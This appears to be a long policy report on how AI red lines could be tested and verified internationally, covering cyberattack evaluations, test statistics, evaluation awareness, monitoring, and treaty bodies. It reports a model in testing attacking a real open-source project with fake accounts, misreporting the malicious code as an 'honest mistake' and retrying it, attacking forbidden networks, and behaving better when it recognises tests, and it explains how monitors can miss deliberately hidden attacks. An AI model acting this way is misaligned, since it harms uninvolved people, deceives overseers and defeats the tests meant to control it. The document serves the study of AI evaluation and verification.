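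In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by permitted means and failed. It then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, where programmers share code, and chose a project there to attack. The project belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for its approval. After an outside developer warned about the code, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to fix it, and tried to slip the code in again. The maintainer never accepted it, and AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

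The testers were partly to blame, because the instructions for some challenges mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. A model that respects its limits should still report that it is stuck, but in seven of ten such runs Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes what happened when AISI replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to count misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it believes it is in a simulation.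 A treaty would need a rule like this, because otherwise a developer could excuse almost any violation in a test by claiming that the model knew nobody would get hurt.

### Has a model crossed the cyberattack line?

Whether a model has crossed a red line depends on how one reads the line. IDAIS worded it as a limit on capability, but a government whose companies had crossed it might argue that it limits only conduct. The word "system" could also mean either the bare model or the product that customers use, with its safeguards.

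| Reading | Evidence | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| The model, without safeguards, is able to carry out a damaging attack | Both Astra models took over Zero Energy in every completed run | Very probably |
| The product, with safeguards, is able to | The safeguards stop most requests but not all | Unclear |
| The system attempts attacks that nobody authorised | Mythos 5 attacked a real project in July | Yes |
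| The system causes serious losses through an attack that nobody authorised | AISI found no harm from the July runs | Not in these tests |

The first answer is not certain because control of a simulated research network is not in itself a financial loss. It seems close to one, though, since an intruder with that control could copy or delete the company's research. The lack of defenders is a better reason for doubt, but the Beijing line does not require the victim to be well defended, and many small companies have no security team.

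The best figure for the second reading comes from OpenAI. In its tests with requests designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give them a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because attempts are not independent and OpenAI applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers risky.

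On the first reading, the model OpenAI has been selling since November 2026 crosses the red line. On the third or fourth, OpenAI may keep the model, but somebody has to establish how it will behave in untested situations.

### Testing for replication

Letting a model copy itself across the real internet would be irresponsible, so researchers test the component skills separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a study from the British institute, divides replication into four stages: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, starting a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five models.

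The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number fell to nine. Models could rent cloud servers and steal weights with simple protection, but they struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to keep copies running for long. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat.

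That conclusion is from April 2025 and does not apply to current models, which are far stronger. The method is still useful, particularly for an early-warning threshold. Success at most of the parts is a warning, but it does not show that a model can do the whole task, because the chance of failure grows with each stage. A model that completes each of four stages 80% of the time, with no second chances, completes all four only 41% of the time. An agent that notices its failures and tries again would do better, so scores on the parts could overstate or understate a model's ability to do the whole task.

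### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer runs a conduct test 300 times and the model never breaks the rule. How often might it still break the rule in use?

If the true violation rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability that all *n* trials come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

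(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, so a model that breaks the rule once in every hundred tasks would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty. If that model did a million tasks a day, it would break the rule 10,000 times a day.

Rare violations are easy to miss. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for misconduct in 54,218 simulated tasks, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a test of 300 tasks would have an 83% chance of producing no serious flags. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 trials with no violations. This is feasible when each trial is a short conversation,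 but longer trials can be too expensive. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs $168, and 300,000 trials at that price would cost about $50 million.

Showing that a model can do something takes much less work than showing that it can't, because one genuine success is enough. Twelve successes in twelve runs put a 95% lower confidence bound of 78% on the success rate under the same conditions. Testers still have to rule out mistakes in their set-up, as the error in Zero Energy shows, but they can do this by repairing the network and running the test again.

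Failure is harder to interpret than success, and the 3/*n* rule does not solve the problem because it covers only the tools and instructions tested. A model that fails 300 times with the same tools and instructions will probably keep failing with them, but it might succeed on the first attempt with better instructions. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

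GPT-6 Astra is a more striking case. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests the security company ran with OpenAI. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the same model had compromised a hardened network in every completed run. The two results do not contradict each other, because the targets were different, but a government that had taken the first as proof of compliance would have been proved wrong within months.

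### When the model recognises the test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each trial is a separate sample of how the model behaves in real use. This assumption fails if the model behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it, because the outcome of every trial then depends on whether the model can recognise this kind of test. Running 300 trials would provide little more evidence about real use than running one.

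If the model recognises 90% of the 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 provide information about its behaviour when it believes the task is real. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in such tasks is about 10%, ten times what the developer thinks. If the model recognises every trial, the test provides no upper bound, and adding more trials of the same kind does not help.

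There is good evidence that models consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model might consider the possibility without believing it, or believe it and behave no differently, so an inspector needs to know how much the belief changes what the model does.

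In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable models a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without a sentence telling them that it was a test of behaviour. With the sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, tests could understate how often a model misbehaves by a factor of about five when the model recognises them.

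Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal states to look for awareness of being tested, and a second model scores whether that awareness shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness was scored as shaping a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, outsiders cannot correct the test results for this effect.

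When AISI and Anthropic repeated the July scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked far less often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. This would be a serious problem for treaty inspectors, who could see violations fall without being able to tell whether models had become safer or only better at recognising tests.

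A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do, but it cannot fake an ability it lacks. Recognising tests therefore casts much more doubt on a finding that the model has not crossed a red line than on a finding that it has.

### Safety cases and outside reviewers

Because clean tests prove so little, a safety case has to combine them with other arguments. For the cyberattack line a developer has roughly three available:

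- The model is not able to carry out a serious attack.
- The model is able to, but the safeguards prevent anyone from using it that way.
- The model would not attack even if it had the chance.

The available evidence gets weaker as a model gets more dangerous. The first argument is the easiest to support, and for years it was enough, but Zero Energy has made it very hard to use for the Astra models, at least for a network with no active defenders. The second depends on the refusal rate, how well the company vets its customers, and the security of the weights, because anyone who stole them would remove the safeguards. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users and monitors how they use it. The third argument relies on tests of conduct, which are the tests most undermined when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

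In October 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from models acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

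The review supports the Venice proposal to give auditors access to internal records, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review also shows that a correct conclusion can soon become outdated. If the risk is low mostly because the models are not capable enough, the next model needs a new argument, and a verification body could not simply renew last year's approval.

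METR reviewed a company's own risk report and had no power to stop anything. Under the Venice scheme, a reviewer's doubts could block further training or release. Probably no current developer would pass if reviewers took the required standard literally. The scientists pointed out that other safety-critical industries routinely produce such safety cases. But aircraft engineers can use well-understood physics to calculate when a part will fail, and nobody has a comparable theory of when a language model will misbehave. Applied strictly, the scheme would stop development above the early-warning threshold until the science improves, which some of its supporters may want. A looser version would leave reviewers to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and American and Chinese reviewers might decide differently.

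### Monitoring after release

Monitoring has an advantage over testing because it covers real tasks, and far more of them than any laboratory could. Usually, a second AI model reviews an agent's actions and, often, the reasoning it writes down as it works. The monitor can block an action before it causes harm, or alert a person. Under the Venice scheme, central databases would also collect incidents, and developers would report when critical systems came to rely on AI.

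The 3/*n* rule still applies here, with a correction for violations the monitor misses. If the monitor detects a fraction *d* of violations, then *n* real tasks without an alarm give an upper bound of about 3/(*dn*) on the violation rate. After a million tasks without an alarm, the bound is about three in a million if the monitor is perfect, and about 30 in a million if it catches only one violation in ten.

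Nobody knows *d* very well, and it may be falling. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

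Developers can estimate the monitor's detection rate, *d*, by planting known violations and counting how many it catches. The estimate applies only to the kinds of violation they think to plant. A model that deliberately hid an attack would probably choose a different kind, and the monitor might catch almost none of those even if the estimate is high.

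## How national AI safety institutes share risk information and standardise tests

One British institute produced most of the evidence about Zero Energy. Before other governments act on such a result, they will want to know exactly how the testers got it and, ideally, to reproduce it. An international network of institutes has worked on this problem since 2024, mostly with easier tests.

### The network and its members

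The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The American National Standards Institute's notice *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) names the United States as the first chair. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

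In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American and British institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests that members pool money, partly to set up a secretariat.

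By late 2026 the network had run three joint testing exercises and published a list of practices its members agree on. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guide, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. All of this work concerns testing methods. The network has not set a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and its guidance is not binding.

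India has an institute but is not a member. China is not a member either, and its absence matters more because a red line that Chinese developers could ignore would do little to reassure the US government.

### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association held its launch event in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the association's main job is to represent China in talks with other institutes. They see this as a sign that China will discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, the forum it usually prefers. As of June 2025, the association did not test models itself.

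Some of its member bodies, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a research body under the industry ministry), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, have run safety evaluations. Some evaluations check for output that the government considers harmful to China's image, and others test whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of this work was sometimes unclear.

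A foreign institute that wanted to compare results would therefore probably have to negotiate with the association and then work with one of its members. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also does work for the military industry, so some Western governments would be reluctant to send it anything about cyberattacks.

### Same model, different scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They chose easy public tests so that they could compare their methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results.

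The Singapore, UK and US institutes all tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by showing it eight worked examples and having it reason step by step. Singapore's score was 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. Staff from the three institutes then read one another's code and logs, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they let the model write. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

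The gap was wider on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, and this time nobody had made a mistake.

| Institute | Examples shown | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Detailed and tuned to the test, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

All three approaches are defensible, so debugging will not reconcile them. For a limit on capability, negotiators could agree to count the highest score any institute gets by fair means, since a lower score may only show that the testers tried less hard. They would need to define "fair", because testers can inflate a score by adjusting their instructions to particular questions.

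### What two institutes have to agree on

Institutes that want comparable results have to settle at least six things before they start:

- **Tasks:** the same questions or targets, in the same version and language.
- **Tools:** the same software, machines and network access for the model to work with.
- **Computing budget:** how many tokens the model may use and how much reasoning effort it applies.
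- **Attempts:** how often the model may try each task, and whether one success is enough.
- **Safeguards:** whether they are on or off, and which tricks testers may use to get around them.
- **Scoring:** who or what marks the answers, and by what criteria.

*Best Practice* (2026), the guide from Seoul by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that scoring always be the same across the models being compared. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. To keep the comparison fair, testers should tune their prompts on one part of the questions and report results only from a separate part, typically 20–30% of the total, that they have not looked at while tuning.

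The guide also warns that two institutes may be testing different systems even when the model has the same name. Companies that host a model sometimes compress its weights or shorten the text it can read, which can make it noticeably less capable. Testers should therefore record the provider and version, and keep full logs.

The guide covers only existing, automatically scored tests, mostly question sets. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of conduct, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. A treaty would need nearly all of these. Zero Energy was a test of agents, the Beijing line on weapons requires comparing people with and without the model, and the line on power seeking is about conduct. After 20 months, the members had agreed on how to run automatically scored tests, and they intend to pay particular attention to agents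 next.

### Testing agents together

The network has already tried joint tests of agents, and the results help to explain why guidance is taking so long. Its second exercise, in early 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and its third tested agents. Nine members took part in each. The United States is not among the participants listed for the second exercise in the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), or for the third in the full report by Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). However, the American centre wrote some of the software for the third exercise.

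Singapore led the half of that exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models, acting as agents, each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The larger model handled between 33% and 57% of tasks safely, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%.

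Scoring was a large source of disagreement. Two other AI models also marked the results, and they disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language. The AI judges were usually more lenient, although both were stricter in Mandarin. When an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the human markers failed it for partial compliance, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished the task. The human markers also could not always agree among themselves on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity.

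A good safety score can reflect a lack of capability. On the Canadian team's tasks about sensitive information, the smaller model scored 8 percentage points better on safety in Farsi than in English. The researchers concluded that it was less capable in Farsi, because it often failed to operate the tools that the harmful instructions required. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their grasp of the language improves.

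The UK led the other half, on cyberattacks. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office gave two openly released models a total of 119 hacking puzzles from two collections. The standard set-up allowed ten attempts at each puzzle and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the testers then varied one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect. Making the output more random clearly lowered one model's performance and hardly affected the other's. Small faults in the tests also affected results, as when one puzzle gave the wrong file name and caused four of ten attempts to fail.

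Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no successes. Seah and colleagues advise setting the limit beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping, but warn that this point may differ for more capable models. It has since risen considerably. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used about 29 times the exercise's standard budget, so if a treaty annex had fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens, every one of those runs would almost certainly have counted as a failure.

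### How the number of attempts changes a score

On about half of the 79 tasks in the larger puzzle collection, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so the number of attempts makes a big difference to the score.

Suppose that a test has 100 tasks. A model always solves 20 of them, never solves 30, and has a 30% chance of solving each of the other 50 on any one attempt. If one success counts as solving the task, the expected score after *k* independent attempts is:

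20 + 50 × (1 − 0.7ᵏ)

| Attempts allowed | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 69% |

If the early-warning threshold were 50%, an institute that allowed one attempt would clear this model, but an institute that allowed three would not. An institute that required success on all ten attempts would report about 20%. All of these results accurately describe the same model, and which measure matters depends on the danger. A thief who can try again unnoticed needs only one success, so the relevant score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the first failure would set off an alarm, the score for a single attempt is more relevant.

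Good logs make it easier to compare tests run with different budgets. In the third exercise, the testers estimated what the models would have scored with a smaller token budget by counting any success that used more tokens than the smaller limit as a failure. The same method works for limits on the number of attempts. Testers cannot use results from a smaller budget to work out the score for a larger one, so two institutes that cannot agree on a budget should both use the larger one.

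### What can be shared, and with whom

Allies can send each other code and logs, as the institutes did in the pilot, but each kind of information carries its own risk when rivals share it.

| Information | Why another state would want it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Its own models may do the same thing | The report reveals a weakness that nobody has fixed yet |
| Test methods | It can repeat the test | Ways of getting a model's best performance can also improve a rival's models, and developers can train on leaked questions |
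| Thresholds | Both sides know when stricter rules begin | Developers aim to score just below the number |
| Results | It learns how close a model is to a red line | It also learns how strong the other side is at cyberattacks |
| Dangerous details, such as working attacks or ways around safeguards | It can check a claim fully | Anyone who gets hold of them can use them |

According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test, but withhold test data on weapons and cyberattacks and anything that helps people get around safeguards. This is sensible, but it makes results somewhat harder to compare. If two institutes write a protocol together but keep their tasks secret from each other, they won't know whether the tasks are equally hard.

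The fullest paper on sharing between rivals is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors published in April 2025. They consider four dangers of working with a rival: it may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage.

They rate written protocols as fairly safe because a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. They also rate verification research as fairly safe because it can often be limited to confirming a claim that both sides have seen, such as how much computing power a training run used, without revealing anything new about the model. A rival could still hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and use it to fake compliance later, so the researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying people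 who find flaws.

Sharing evaluation methods is riskier, mainly because the techniques for getting a model's best performance in tests can also help developers improve their products. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, began as a simple way to raise its scores, and developers later built the idea into their products. Sharing infrastructure has a similar problem, because software or computing power for safety research is often useful for other research.

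The United States shared safety technology with an enemy in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and his colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident, which might likewise make rival countries safer without revealing how their AI systems work.

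Their ranking reflects reasoned judgements about risk and does not measure the benefits of each kind of cooperation. None of the 22 authors lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution, so the paper is better evidence of what Western governments might accept than of what the Chinese government would. They judge that rivals can most safely share evaluations of matters such as false or biased content, but the red lines mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Sensible first exchanges with China would therefore cover incident definitions, reporting forms, written protocols and thresholds, while each country kept its sensitive tests to itself.

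An institute can share information only about incidents it hears about. After a series of escapes by AI agents from their containment, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called voluntary reports from companies insufficient. Arnold wants reporting to be mandatory, with powers to investigate serious incidents.

### Who lets the testers in

The institutes in the pilot could test Llama without permission because its weights were public. To test a closed model before release, an institute needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to give access. The EU's AI Act is such a law, and allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models. Britain has relied on consent. Hersey (2024) noted in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that by November 2024 the UK seemed to be leaning away from forcing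 developers to hand over models for testing.

The United States has taken a more confusing route. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and then a framework under which developers may ask whether an unreleased model falls within its scope. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out.

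Ten days later the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models temporarily, according to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Read literally, such a ban would also shut out testers at allied institutes. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

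In one respect this is progress towards the scheme that the scientists proposed in Venice. The NYU centre argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Such a test in effect sets an early-warning threshold, but other governments cannot adopt that threshold if they are not allowed to see it.

The framework's rules are also secret. The administration finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the organisation.

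Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examines the government's letter of 30 October. Officials withheld all 60 pages they found. Most are messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release. The government drew those names from confidential customer lists, so there is a plausible commercial reason to hide them. The framework itself is only seven pages, and the government claims that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That may be true of some details, but withholding the whole framework leaves foreign governments unable to find out even which models it covers or what the government asks of developers.

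### Can the institutes be the first stage of verification?

The argument for starting with the institutes is that they already exist and know how to test. In the pilot, three of them found the cause of a misleading score within weeks, which no new international body could have done. Their staff would also be the obvious hires for such a body.

One weakness of these institutes is that governments can change them faster than they can build a reputation. The American institute opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A month later, an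 Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the center as a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The same story, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), adds that officials there had been told to report informally to a White House office.

Closer ties to the White House could give the centre more influence over American companies. They also make its findings less useful abroad, because a foreign government will wonder whether the White House approved them. Britain's institute has less legal power, but it published the Zero Energy results along with the mistake in its own set-up, so outsiders can judge the results for themselves.

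A rival country would see a conflict of interest even in a completely independent institute. When an American institute reports that an American model is below a red line, China has to rely on the American side's claim. In arms control, such a report would be a declaration, and verification would begin when someone else checked it. American testers can already check many of the best Chinese models without permission, because their developers publish the weights. But the best American models are closed, and Chinese testers are unlikely to be among the US government's trusted partners.

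## What kind of international body could do the verifying

An international body could tell China whether a closed American model had crossed a red line, so that China would not have to rely on the American government's claim. The Chinese government would believe the answer only if it trusted the people who ran the body and the people who did the tests. Proposals for such a body differ on who would belong, decide, inspect and pay, partly because they give it different jobs.

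### Which jobs need a treaty

| Job | What states can do without a treaty | What a treaty would add |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards for tests | Agree on methods, as the network of institutes already does | A duty to use them |
| Audit national regulators | Invite reviewers | A duty to admit reviewers and fix what they find |
| Receive declarations of data centres and training runs | Report voluntarily | Penalties for leaving something out |
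| Inspect sites | Invite inspectors | A right to enter when the host would rather refuse |
| Judge compliance | Publish an opinion | A finding that members have to act on |
| Update the red lines | Issue a new statement | A change that also binds states that disliked it |

Governments could start on standards, audits and declarations right away, but voluntary arrangements tend to be patchy. Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had a political commitment to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many do not send them.

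Inspections need national law as well as a treaty, because a treaty doesn't by itself give foreign inspectors the right to enter a private company's building. The US Congress passed such a law for chemical weapons inspections in 1998, the year after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The body and the prohibitions can come from separate agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as separate proposals. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the NPT, which bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons, took effect only in 1970. Governments could therefore set up an AI body to collect declarations while they were still arguing about the red lines, but it could not judge compliance until they agreed on them.

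### Auditing the regulators

The IDAIS Venice statement leaves most of the work to national authorities. Each state's authority would keep a register of models, receive disclosures from developers and set tripwires (conditions that trigger a response). The international body would bring these authorities together, help them audit one another's rules and make sure every state adopted at least these basic measures. States would work towards accepting one another's approvals, and could close their markets to developers from a state that fell short.

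The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, does something similar without a treaty. Experts from its members assess one another's laws and how well officials enforce them, and the task force publishes lists of countries with serious failings. Foreign banks become wary of doing business with a listed country, which costs it money. Many governments have changed their laws to get off the list.

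An auditor of AI regulators could check whether a regulator has the power to stop a training run, whether its staff can test a model, and whether it has ever refused anything. But the auditor would mostly be reading files, and might never learn of a military laboratory outside the regulator's remit. The audit also means little if the regulator can't say no to its own government, and neither the Chinese nor the American testers are independent of theirs.

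Closing markets would put much more pressure on a small state than on the United States or China, which both have huge markets at home. It would also do little about published weights. The American government could apply more pressure by restricting access to its companies' chips. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes the government's aim of having the world run American models on American hardware, partly to keep control over increasingly powerful AI. The government would probably be reluctant to let an international body decide when to restrict that access.

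The scientists proposed global funds for research into safety and verification. The funds would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. The scientists did not propose a voting rule or a budget for the body.

### Inspectors who work for the body

The organisers of the Global Call suggested a body modelled on the IAEA, which has its own inspectors. The agency has about 180 member states, and a 35-seat Board of Governors runs it between the yearly meetings of all members. The outgoing board chooses 13 of the governors, mainly from states with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. The board decides most questions by majority vote, and no state has a veto. All members help fund the agency, with richer states paying more.

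A suspected violation goes through several stages:

1. A state declares its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declaration.
2. The inspectors report any problem to the director general, who takes it to the board.
3. The board votes on whether the state has broken its agreement.
4. If it has, the board refers the case to the UN Security Council.
5. The Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

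Enforcement can be slow. An Iranian exile group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and voted 27 to 3 in February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. The first sanctions came in December 2006, more than four years after the revelation. In about four years, AI went from the first version of ChatGPT to models that can take over a hardened network.

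The IAEA's record is also weak evidence about how inspections of the United States and China would go. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, which do not have to accept the full inspections that other members do, though they open some civilian sites voluntarily. With AI, the states that most need checking are those with the leading developers. The United States and China also have vetoes in the Security Council, so referring either of them there would achieve nothing unless the accused state agreed.

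The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, is a better precedent for inspecting great powers. The convention applies the same rules to all its members, and inspectors have watched both the United States and Russia destroy their stockpiles. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

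Any member of the convention can demand a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member state. The visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, so an accused state and a few allies cannot block it. But no member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that asks for a visit may have to reveal how it got its information, and it can expect a request in return.

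Voting rules strongly affected efforts to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In 2017, Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN–OPCW investigation. The next year, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors and no body to judge compliance. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. From 1995 to 2001 negotiators tried to add an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. The convention later got a support office, which opened with three staff. AI companies and intelligence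 agencies could make almost the same argument against data centre inspections as the United States made against the draft.

### A coalition that caps training

A much stricter scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect the halt to last decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and any other state could join.

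The treaty would limit training compute:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

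DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was trained with about three times the general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Training compute is easy to count, so their cap is more precise than any of the Beijing lines, but it would also stop many harmless models.

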